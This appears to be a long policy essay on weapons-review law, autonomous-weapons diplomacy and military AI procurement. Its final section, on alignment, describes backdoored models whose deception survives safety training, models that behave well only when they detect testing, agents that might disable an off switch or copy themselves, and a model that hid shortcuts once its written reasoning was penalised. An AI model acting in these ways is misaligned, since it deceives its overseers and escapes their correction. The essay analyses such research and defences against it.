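The usual figure for states known to review weapons is "fewer than 20". Buchan still uses it in 2026, but he takes it from a 2019 article by Patrick Griffiths in The Strategist, an Australian policy publication. The figure is worldwide, so it includes the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol. That leaves at most 17 parties, about one in ten, that were known to carry out the reviews the Protocol requires.

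The true number could be higher, though probably not by much, because a ministry may review weapons without announcing it and some states may have started since 2019. Fourteen states took part when Britain held a forum in 2015 for governments to compare their methods, and only eight sent experts to Australia's 2024 meeting on autonomous weapons. A state on the list may also review only some of its weapons.

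The argument about demand depends more on which states review weapons than on how many do. A small army that imports a few dozen drones has little influence over their design, whether or not its lawyers review them. The United States, Britain, Germany and Israel all hold reviews, and all develop advanced weapons or pay others to. The argument can therefore hold even if few states review weapons, but it would be much weaker if Russia and China fielded AI agents that no lawyer had examined.

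### Whether the duty binds states outside the Protocol

India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey are also outside the Protocol, and all four use military drones. Article 36 binds them only if it has become customary law, which forms only when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it.

It is hard to prove that a rule in a widely joined treaty is also customary law, because few states remain outside the treaty whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox. In 1969, the International Court of Justice suggested that "very widespread and representative participation" in a treaty might be enough. Supporters of a customary duty to review weapons can point to the Protocol's membership and to the St Petersburg Declaration, which contained an early version of the idea.

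Buchan sees two problems with this reasoning. Most parties probably do not comply, so their membership is poor evidence of a general practice. Supporters could answer that a government that neglects its reviews without denying the duty is violating the rule, which does not show that the rule doesn't exist. His second objection is harder to answer. Because the treaty already binds its parties, the conduct of states outside it deserves particular weight. Only two of those states are known to review weapons, and neither has accepted that it must. The United States has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel called reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons, but did not call them obligatory.

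A later statement by Turkey gives the doubters more support. On the last day of the expert talks in September 2026, Turkey's delegate said that each state would conduct legal reviews "in accordance with its own obligations", according to a United Nations transcript. The delegate added that Turkey's acceptance of the text did not mean that the text reflected settled customary law.

A customary duty to review weapons would make it harder for the United States and Israel to end their reviews, because a change of policy would no longer be enough. It would probably have less effect on the other states outside the Protocol. Nine in ten treaty members seem to ignore a duty they accepted in writing, so an unwritten one is unlikely to change what India or Iran buys.

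### What is known of five national systems

Britain has published the most about its review procedure, though it does not publish its lawyers' opinions. Australia's 2024 guide covers in more detail how lawyers and engineers should handle autonomous weapons. Both countries are parties to the Protocol and treat review as a legal duty.

Israel has confirmed that it reviews new weapons, but outsiders know very little about which software it includes or what its lawyers decide.

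Russia and China are parties, so they have the same duty as Britain and Australia, but neither has published a comparable account of its procedure. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026, Russia said that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing case for further restrictions and thought that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Under that approach, compliance would depend heavily on national reviews, because a Russian lawyer would be almost the only person who could stop an unlawful Russian weapon before it reached the front. Without a published procedure, other governments cannot tell whether anyone in Russia carries out these reviews.

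### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China has said more about which weapons it would ban than about how it reviews them. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable kind five features:

1. It carries enough force to kill.
2. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
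3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expected.

The paper describes the list as incomplete, but readers usually assume that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. Treating any one feature as enough would make little sense, because it would rule out ordinary artillery shells, which nobody can terminate after firing.

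If all five are necessary, the definition covers only a weapon that few generals would want. It would forbid a self-improving drone that attacks everything it meets and ignores every command to stop. It would not forbid the same drone if operators could recall it, or if its software never changed. A drone that regularly mistakes buses for troop carriers would also be acceptable, provided it was designed to distinguish between them. Existing law might still prohibit some of these weapons, because the Protocol's ban on indiscriminate weapons binds China regardless of its working paper.

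A supplier could satisfy the definition just by adding a stop command or just by freezing the model. The paper also does not specify whether a stop command counts if an enemy can jam it. China's position is therefore weak evidence that Chinese buyers will demand reliable agents, though it suggests that they dislike weapons they cannot switch off.

### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

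Many other governments also favour a two-part approach, in which states would ban autonomous weapons that no one can use lawfully and regulate the rest. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the rules on self-destructing landmines. The treaty's expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss what the regulations might say.

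The first part of the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft would ban the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. States would also refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring them. States could keep a few for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them once they were no longer needed.

A further ban applies if a weapon's effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This is close to the narrow reading of the existing rule, because it prohibits a particular use and leaves the weapon available for others. The underwater drone released among enemy warships would probably pass, because its navy can foresee that it will hit a warship, though not which one. The word "anticipated" still adds a requirement, because a commander who had no idea what a swarm would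 do in a town could not rely on luck to keep the damage small.

The second part requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over weapons that states may keep. Some of the measures it lists, such as a fixed area and duration, are limits that a weapons reviewer can already impose.

The draft's provision on legal review repeats the wording of Article 36 but applies it to every state, including those outside the Protocol. In December the text said only that states "should" hold reviews. By the last day of the September talks it said "must", and Turkey made its statement to try to keep the stronger word from creating a new duty for states outside the Protocol. The draft also encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

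The chair of the group recorded a broad understanding that defines autonomous weapons by what a system "is capable of", not by what its designers intended it for. Under the Pentagon's directive, a drone that could attack by itself is semi-autonomous if an operator approves every strike. The same drone would seem to count as autonomous under the definition the chair recorded. A supplier could not then avoid the rules by selling an autonomous weapon with instructions to keep a person involved.

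### What the final text lost

In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought the draft was good enough to be the basis of a treaty. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singled out a paragraph that required an autonomous weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC wrote that this paragraph, together with the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, put the existing law on indiscriminate weapons into practical form. The draft also called for tests in realistic and variable environments.

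The ICRC still wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it believed they would pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers in any realistic combat. It also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. Negotiators had removed an earlier version of that limit.

Governments did not add these rules, and they removed some that were already in the draft. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports on a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethics, and a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch found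 that references to explainability, traceability, design and development had also been removed.

The remaining text says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot operate within the law. The chair described the result as a compromise in which every delegation had made difficult concessions. Austria complained about the late changes but called the agreed text a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

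For the argument about AI agents, which words were deleted matters more than how many. A state can limit an agent's effects by keeping it in an empty area, and can control it by giving an operator a stop button, but neither measure makes the agent's functioning predictable. The two countries removed "predictable" and "reliable", the words most likely to make a ministry ask its developers for better behaviour. Removing "design and development" has a similar effect, because a rule that applies only to use leaves the matter to commanders after engineers have finished the weapon.

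The United States might reply that it demands reliability at home, since President Trump's June memorandum requires it of military AI. But a government can want its own weapons to be reliable and still refuse to let other states judge whether they are. The memorandum is better evidence that military self-interest creates demand than that international law does.

### The conference of November 2026

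The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to make the next decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. JURIST reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such a treaty or were open to one. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block what the majority wants.

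Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites reports from Politico and NPR that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Germany supported an "international instrument" but did not insist that it be binding.

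The final text became weaker overnight. Løvold (2026) describes the changes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, though he works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Under the draft at around two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

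The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The group's previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The group has therefore moved from listing possible contents to writing the document, but any member can still refuse to adopt it or insist that it be voluntary.

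Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology "is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Not all states that review weapons support a treaty. Belgium and New Zealand do, but the United States, Britain and Israel reportedly resisted binding rules. Their resistance is consistent with a belief that existing law is sufficient and that national lawyers can apply it. Russia openly argues that existing law is sufficient. But if governments want to rely on existing law instead of a treaty, the quality of their reviews becomes more important, and the United States insists that its own reviews are a matter of policy.

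### The summit in A Coruña

Not all the major powers have accepted voluntary rules either. In February 2026 more than 80 delegations went to A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series the Netherlands started in 2023. Ermert (2026), reporting for the German technology site heise online, writes that only 35 of the 80 states represented signed its recommendations. Germany signed, but the United States and China did not. About 60 states had endorsed a similar text in Seoul in 2024.

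The modest recommendations were that governments assess the risks of military AI before using it, make sure that national policy complies with international law, and document decisions so that investigators can establish who was responsible. States that hold serious weapons reviews should already do most of this, so the low number of signatures probably has more to do with reluctance to sign any common text than with the burden of these commitments.

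Participants at the summit also disagreed about what control means. Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, said it was outdated to insist that a person must always trigger a weapon, because even some conventional systems no longer work that way. He wanted rules that assign responsibility throughout the chain of command and the life of the weapon. A supplier trying to meet a Dutch requirement for control might therefore spend its money on records and clear handovers, and still let the weapon fire without a person triggering it.

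Some participants hoped that states might at least agree on a database of incidents involving military AI. Reviewers could use it to learn how agents fail in conditions that nobody had thought to test. It would work only if states admitted their failures, and an enemy could learn from the same entries.

### Whether demanding control is a disadvantage

A government that insists on controllable agents may be at a disadvantage against an enemy that does not, partly because testing takes time. Showing that a drone very rarely misidentifies vehicles could take about 300 days of trials. An enemy that skips the trials can field its drone most of a year earlier, learn from the drone's mistakes in battle, and replace it before the government finishes testing.

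Ukraine and Russia already use weapons that attack without a link to an operator. The Dutch Asser Institute's *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (2026), a summary of an article by its researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The dead were probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the area chosen for attack: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". An army that required its drones to distinguish soldiers from civilians in that area would have had to wait for better software or leave the attack to people.

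The same example also supports the opposite answer. Kokhanovskyy's customers limited their drones by choosing where the drones would attack. That limit hardly hindered them, and it helped protect their own side, since a swarm that wandered off might have killed Ukrainian soldiers. Recall signals, time limits and fixed areas protect the army that uses them as well as civilians, so a state that demands them puts itself at little disadvantage to one that does not. The United States probably kept the timers on its mines for much the same reason.

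Accuracy can have military value too. On a busy road, the drone that misidentifies 2% of vehicles makes about 40 strikes and hits about 20 military vehicles. If each strike uses up a drone, half the drones are wasted. An army would need only half as many drones to hit the same targets if they made no mistakes, so it could pay up to twice the price for each one without spending more overall. In the enemy assembly area, which has only five civilian vehicles, mistakes waste about one strike in 200, so military grounds alone would justify almost no extra cost.

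These figures suggest that demanding control puts a state at a disadvantage mainly when accuracy is expensive or slow to achieve. If a reliable drone costs three times as much as an unreliable one, an enemy willing to kill civilians can buy more firepower for the same money, even on the busy road. The careful state can accept that disadvantage, keep its drones away from civilians, or lower its standard. It may still gain something not counted in these figures, such as permission to use an ally's bases.

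A treaty could reduce the disadvantage if rivals accepted the same standard and could check each other's compliance. Supporters who have given up on the convention could negotiate elsewhere without Russia or the United States, as governments did for the Mine Ban Treaty, but the new rules would then mostly bind the states that least need restraining. Compliance would also be harder to check than with older weapons. Investigators can count unexploded bomblets, but they cannot tell from a drone's wreckage how many trials its software passed, so governments would have to share their test records or trust each other's claims.

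## How legal requirements reach suppliers and research budgets

Article 36 binds states but not the companies that build their weapons. A reviewer's condition therefore changes an AI agent's design only if a defence ministry requires the supplier to meet it and pays someone to check the result.

### From a legal condition to a budget line

Suppose a lawyer approves a drone for use near towns on condition that it does not attack marked ambulances. Before engineers can build to that requirement, an official has to decide how often the drone may be wrong and in what circumstances. The limit might be fewer than one error per 1,000 ambulances, in daylight, from up to 500 metres. A contracting officer then makes payment depend on meeting that limit. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to confirm it, and the ministry has to budget for them. At $200 each, the trials would cost $600,000,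 and much of that cost would recur whenever the supplier retrained the model.

The law does not specify how high a probability counts as sufficient certainty about a target, which makes it difficult to choose a figure. Sari and Evans (2026) examine this problem for the UK Ministry of Defence and its suppliers in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*. They point out that there is no agreement on whether "a high level of certainty" means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. If a system's probabilities are accurate, about 28 of every 100 vehicles it scores at 0.72 will not be military, compared with two of every 100 at 0.98. A company cannot tell whether its product is finished unless it knows which figure its customer wants.

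GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a US audit of 13 purchases by four federal agencies, describes what happens when a buyer leaves such figures out. One of the purchases was Maven, which analyses imagery to find possible targets for people to assess. Officials said the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the software quickly. They then found that they could not hold the vendors to weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance requirements to later contracts. A lawyer who had wanted Maven to recognise hospitals would have had the same difficulty holding the vendors to that, since a vendor owes only what its contract specifies.

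The type of contract also affects what a buyer can require. Disaster-relief officials told GAO that they had used an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the vendor to test its AI after the award. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, using a procedure largely exempt from ordinary procurement rules. Such agreements can reduce transparency, but they also give a buyer who knows what it wants more freedom to write unusual conditions.

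Suppliers can charge for AI every year, which makes continuing review conditions expensive. If a reviewer wants the supplier to monitor and retest the software throughout its life, the ministry has to fund that work from the same recurring budget as the licence. The US Army rejected one proposal that priced the licence for targeting software on a new infantry vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

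### When the lawyers arrive late

AI now reaches the British armed forces by two routes. In the older route, the Ministry of Defence identifies a need and writes the requirements, and its lawyers can hold their first review when it commits money to development. In the newer route, a company builds a product with private investment and then looks for a military buyer. The arms company Anduril advertises that "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need".

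Article 36 imposes no duty while a company designs a weapon independently of government. Sari and Evans also argue that the article does not prohibit a state from developing or possessing a weapon it could never lawfully use. Lawand and colleagues argue that a state must halt a project if the reviewer rejects the weapon. Even this stricter rule would not stop a company from spending its investors' money beforehand.

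If the first review finds a serious problem in a finished product, the ministry can pay for a redesign, restrict the product's use or abandon it. Sari and Evans warn that it may instead stretch the law, and they expect the pressure to do so to grow with the money already spent and the urgency of the military need. Even an honest reviewer may settle for a restriction, which is quicker than a redesign and leaves the supplier with no new engineering to do.

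Some other laws do apply to companies. Under Britain's Geneva Conventions Act 1957, a supplier's employees can be criminally liable if they aid a grave breach of the Conventions, such as an attack launched knowing it will cause excessive civilian harm. The British government also refuses export licences where it sees a clear risk that a buyer will use the product for serious violations of humanitarian law. Both rules concern how a product is used, so they affect its design only indirectly. The export rule probably has more effect on a company that hopes to sell the same drone model to several countries.

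Companies also have a commercial reason to consider the law, since customers will not buy software they cannot lawfully use. Palantir, which supplies data and targeting software to several armed forces, accepts a responsibility to ensure that its customers' legal obligations inform its products. Sari and Evans note that this falls short of promising compliance. But most British AI companies are small, and many have no in-house lawyers. Their investors want them to build and sell quickly, so an early legal assessment looks like a delay.

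Much software would fall outside Article 36 review even if the ministry's lawyers started earlier. Sari and Evans exclude systems that only advise a commander, because they don't consider such systems weapons, means or methods of warfare. They would treat a system as a method if its target nominations went to other weapons without a decision in between. Their reading is narrower than Buchan's or Klonowska's, and it leaves the commander responsible for software whose maker never had to satisfy a weapons reviewer.

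One proposal is for Britain's Ministry of Defence to decide what the law requires of particular uses of AI, turn that into performance requirements and tell companies early. The team that reviews British weapons would be the natural source of this advice, but it currently has no mandate to deal with start-ups that are new to defence, and its capacity is already stretched.

### Britain's rules on dependable AI

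British defence policy on AI already requires much of what a weapons reviewer might ask for. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to nearly all the ministry's AI, from weapons to personnel software. Project teams must define the conditions in which a system will work and constrain its behaviour, which may mean limiting where it operates, when it operates or what it does. They must also set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

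Teams must show that a system behaves safely when it receives inputs outside its intended conditions. After an update, they must test old abilities as well as new ones, in case retraining has weakened or erased the old ones. They must hold AI the ministry buys to the same standard as AI it develops itself, and require suppliers that build on other companies' software to explain why this has not undermined confidence in the product. A company that wanted British contracts could reasonably hire engineers to meet these rules.

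Teams may adapt requirements they cannot meet if they manage the extra risk, even though the rules repeatedly use the word "must". A cover note calls the rules in many ways an "ideal end state", because the tools for meeting them are still in development. The most serious ethical risks are referred to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers.

JSP 936 derives its requirements mainly from five ethical principles, including reliability and human responsibility, and has little to do with weapons review. The ministry argues that following these principles produces more effective equipment. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in JSP 936's discussion of the two subjects. They add that its passages on assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system can be relied on, do not mention legal questions. Suppliers must obtain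 their own legal advice about developing their products, but only the ministry can say how Britain interprets the laws of war.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) state that "Responsible AI is not free" and call for budgets to cover training, skills and technical assurance. Britain's new defence innovation agency has £400 million a year to help businesses develop ideas for the armed forces, and in June 2025 the government announced more than £4 billion for autonomous systems. A small part of either sum could pay for a lot of testing if officials wrote it into the contracts.

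### What DARPA has paid for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has worked on trustworthy machines for more than a decade. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) began in 2012 and aimed to protect vehicles from hackers. Researchers used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. In a 2015 trial, hackers given access to one part of the computer system on Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, could not reach the flight controls.

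The helicopter used seL4, an operating-system kernel that isolates programs running on the same computer from one another. Australian researchers had verified seL4 before HACMS began, and it became open-source software in 2014, so civilian developers can now use it to confine AI agents. The programme shows that military funding can improve publicly available containment tools. It is weak evidence that weapons law has any influence, because an air force would want to stop enemies from hacking its helicopters even if no law required it.

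DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to deal with machines that learn, which are harder to verify because nobody writes out their behaviour line by line. In one project, researchers tested an experimental Boeing system that used a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. They used software to search a flight simulator for conditions that made the aircraft drift, and in some of them it left the runway. They worked out the causes and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures. The software is public, and a weapons reviewer could use the same method to look for scenes in which a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. But the aim was to make vehicles safe and dependable, which pilots and airlines also want.

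ASIMOV comes closer to what weapons reviewers do. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts for ways to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The contractors include Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Launches Ethics Program for Autonomous Systems* reports that they are to build prototype software that generates test scenarios. The programme produces benchmarks and does not develop autonomous systems.

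A commander has less obvious reason to ask for DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* (ASIMOV) program than for a helicopter that resists hackers. Even so, DARPA justifies the program by the rapid spread of autonomy in civilian and military life. The program addresses law through an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications. If its benchmarks turn out well, a reviewer could ask for a minimum score, which would give suppliers a definite target for training and testing.

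According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, researchers will build tools for red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, and use the tools to assess autonomous ground and air systems in operational conditions. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records an award to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. Reviewers need this evidence because an enemy may make a drone misidentify civilians. Commanders need it at least as much, since the same method could make the drone ignore enemy tanks or attack friendly ones.

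Another motive for this research is to use AI sooner. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes the Pentagon's slow adoption of AI partly to uncertainty about testing, assurance and buying. It proposes that developers make explicit claims about a system and collect evidence for each, ranging from the origin of the training data to security tests. A legal condition could be one of those claims, but the framework's purpose is to combine rigour with speed.

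### The 2027 request

Research of this kind competes with much larger plans to buy drones and computers. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) asks Congress for $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy, as part of a total military request of $1.45 trillion.

| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Drones and other uncrewed systems, and signals of future orders to industry | $16.9 billion |
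| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying autonomous forces | $13.5 billion |
| Software and controls that let autonomous systems work together | $4.5 billion |
| Personnel, exercises and training | $4.3 billion |
| Government AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| Other AI projects | $2.9 billion |

The first five items make up a $53.6 billion drone programme. A year earlier, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The new figure is four times as large, but the two totals do not cover the same things, and the Pentagon calls the new one a multi-year investment.

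The $4.5 billion for software and controls is the most likely source of money for controllable agents. It covers mission control, ways for people to give orders by stating their intent, and tests against real systems. The Department of War wants the software to make large numbers of machines work together, and does not mention legal review as a reason. This part of the request has no separate budget line for testing. Reserving 1% of the drone programme's budget for testing would provide $536 million.

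That would be more than twice the 2026 budget of the group responsible for autonomous warfare, which would rise from $226 million to $54 billion, according to Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026). At a hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than Directive 3000.09 was designed for, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. More money could relieve a shortage of testers, but a group that has to spend more than 200 times its previous budget will be under pressure to place orders before the tests are ready.

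### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress set the Pentagon deadlines for assessing AI in the defence authorization act for the 2026 budget year, whose AI provisions Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) analyse in *The NDAA*. Section 1533 requires a team from across the department to write, by 1 June 2027, a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and a check on compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

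Congress set no minimum performance, so suppliers won't know what the framework requires until the team writes it. The president's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until early October 2026 to update its procurement rules so that it can adopt the newest models quickly. The Pentagon may therefore buy several generations of models before the framework exists. A major system has at least 500 users in the department, which could exclude a cyber agent that forty specialists use to attack enemy networks. The act doesn't make clear how the Pentagon should assess smaller systems.

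Section 1535 creates a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Senior officials must propose policies for assessing and governing these systems, with technical guardrails that preserve human decision-making. This provision is the closest to the concerns of alignment researchers. It came with no dedicated staff or budget, and the committee only has to meet once every three months. Its report is due on 31 January 2027. At the end of June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that the committee had been created by the April deadline.

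Section 1513 reaches suppliers more directly. It requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI, covering dangers such as tampering and corrupted training data, and to apply them to contractors through its procurement rules or similar action. The department must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. In his January strategy, Defence Secretary Hegseth had already judged "imperfect alignment" a smaller danger than moving too slowly.

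Another provision, section 1061, now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of waiving the senior review for an autonomous weapon, explaining why and how long the waiver should last. Legislators can then ask what evidence the review would have required. None of the four provisions depends on the law against indiscriminate weapons, and the Pentagon could carry out all of them without changing how its lawyers review a weapon.

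### Whether commanders would have paid anyway

The evidence so far favours the view that law adds little to what commanders want. HACMS was a response to fear of hackers, and SABER is a response to fear of enemy deception. The Pentagon's newest software rules also fit this view. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that since September a person must approve any AI-written change to functions critical to safety or security. Developers must also keep records of the models they use. Officials gave security, accountability and transparency as reasons for the rules. An army would want most of these requirements even without Article 36.

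The reasons officials give for funding research are imperfect evidence of their motives. A research manager who wants money for safer targeting will probably tell Congress about military advantage, even if a lawyer's complaint started the project. The Pentagon's requirements documents might show more of the lawyers' influence, but many are secret. Law and military interest can also support the same safeguard, in which case the law may matter only when a commander would rather not spend money on it.

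The case that the law creates demand is stronger where a safeguard mainly protects people on the other side. Sari and Evans consider software that selects enemy soldiers as targets. A soldier who clearly surrenders is no longer a lawful target, so putting the system into service may be unlawful if the software cannot recognise surrender. Commanders have some interest in taking prisoners, but they might well prefer to spend the money on range or resistance to jamming.

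Suppose a supplier offers two versions of a drone. The first finds 95 of every 100 tanks and attacks an ambulance once in 200 missions. The second finds 80 of every 100 tanks and attacks an ambulance once in 20,000 missions. A commander who counts only destroyed tanks will choose the first, and so will one who also cares about friendly troops, if the ambulances all belong to the enemy. A weapons reviewer can prohibit flying the first drone near hospitals, however many extra tanks it destroys.

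Ethical policy gives requirements weaker protection than law does. Under JSP 936, teams may sometimes have to trade ethical risks against operational effectiveness, though they must halt a project whose risks are unacceptable. Sari and Evans call legal compliance a "non-negotiable baseline", and a British commander has no authority to waive it to get a better weapon. This is the most valuable thing law could add to the market for AI agents, because suppliers can invest more confidently in a requirement that the next commander cannot drop.

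In practice the baseline is easier to move than that phrase implies. Sari and Evans acknowledge that governments have considerable room to interpret the law, and the proportionality rule takes military advantage into account. The ministry can also keep the first drone and ban it from the area around hospitals, in which case the supplier would lose some sales but would not have to do new research. The legal requirement leads to spending on a better drone only if the army needs to fight near those hospitals and the ministry has put the ambulance test into the contract before the supplier starts work.

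## Whether work done for weapons reviews would help align AI agents

The argument's sixth premise, that what militaries buy helps alignment, depends on how suppliers satisfy a reviewer as well as on how much a ministry pays them. For example, a supplier can make a drone much better at recognising ambulances without learning anything about how to align a general-purpose agent.

Anthropic's *Alignment*, a description of the company's research team, sets the goal of future models that "remain helpful, honest, and harmless". An army would want an agent to help its officers and be honest with them, but would not want a weapon to be harmless. A weapons reviewer also judges an agent in its expected use, while alignment researchers want it to keep behaving well in situations nobody listed beforehand, including when it thinks no one is watching.

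### What reviewers ask for and what alignment researchers want

| Review condition | Cheapest way to meet it | Related aim in alignment research | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope | Fuel limits, passwords, access lists | An agent that keeps to its task even when it could exceed it | Small |
| Reliable stopping | A switch that cuts power or access | An agent that does not evade the switch | Large only if the agent could interfere |
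| Predictable behaviour | Many trials in the approved setting | Intended goals that persist in unfamiliar settings | Partial |
| Records | A log the agent cannot alter | Honest accounts of what the agent did and why | Large if the log has to cover reasons |
| Resistance to tampering | Guarded data and software, red teams | No hidden behaviour that tests fail to reveal | Large |

Most scope limits work from outside the system, but some can be built into the model. A July 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a way to confine knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules of a language model, which an operator can switch on or off. An army could use this to remove knowledge of hacking from the agent that orders its fuel. Civilian developers could use the method too, but it changes only an agent's knowledge and not its goals.

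If an agent could disable its off switch, or copy itself to another machine before an operator acts, testers have to give it the chance and see whether it does so. Alignment researchers need the same test, because they want agents that accept correction even when they could avoid it.

Repeated trials are best at measuring random failures. In February 2026 Anthropic's researchers asked whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing goals nobody intended, or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. Nonsensical actions resemble the scatter of artillery shells, so more trials give a better estimate of how often they occur. An agent with an unintended goal, however, could pass every trial and then act on that goal at its first good opportunity. A ministry might therefore pay for 30,000 trials and learn little about the failure that worries alignment researchers most.

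More realistic trials would help alignment researchers as much as weapons reviewers, because a model may behave well only when it notices it is being tested. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri uses AI agents to build test environments for other models. In March 2026, Anthropic researchers measured how easily these tests could be told apart from real use, and tried giving the testing agent resources from real deployments. Few organisations could supply better resources for this than an army, which has its own command software and holds large exercises.

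Military and alignment interests overlap most on tampering. An enemy who corrupts a model's training data wants to install a backdoor, so that the model passes every test but misbehaves when it meets a trigger, such as a certain date or a pattern painted on a roof. In January 2024 alignment researchers at Anthropic reported that they had deliberately trained language models to be secretly malicious in this way, and that some of the deception survived later safety training. Three months later Anthropic researchers found that a simple probe of a model's internal activity could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. In March 2026 they released 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, which anyone can use to practise detecting such behaviours.

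An army that fears backdoors has a direct interest in better methods of this kind, and the methods might also find bad behaviour that no enemy planted. They may work less well on such behaviour, because a goal that arises by accident during training could leave different traces from one that researchers inserted. Even so, this is the strongest argument for the sixth premise. It supports the fifth less, because commanders fear sabotage whether or not a lawyer reviews the weapon.

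### How a demand for records could backfire

A reviewer who asks why an agent attacked a lorry will probably receive the agent's written reasoning, the text a language model produces while it works through a task. The Senate's draft defence bill, which calls for records of targeting "logic", would encourage suppliers to save this reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a training penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved more than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

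A defence contract could easily lead a supplier to do deliberately what happened earlier by accident. If payment depends on reasoning that looks lawful, the supplier will be tempted to train the model until its reasoning does. A better contract would require the supplier to save the reasoning and forbid training on it. That clause would cost the ministry little and follow a practice that at least one leading developer already supports.

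### Why a reviewer can stop at containment

The law limits a weapon's effects more than its behaviour, so a reviewer can approve an agent confined to three isolated military servers without knowing how it would behave elsewhere. A rival supplier that had spent years on alignment would charge more for an agent that received the same approval.

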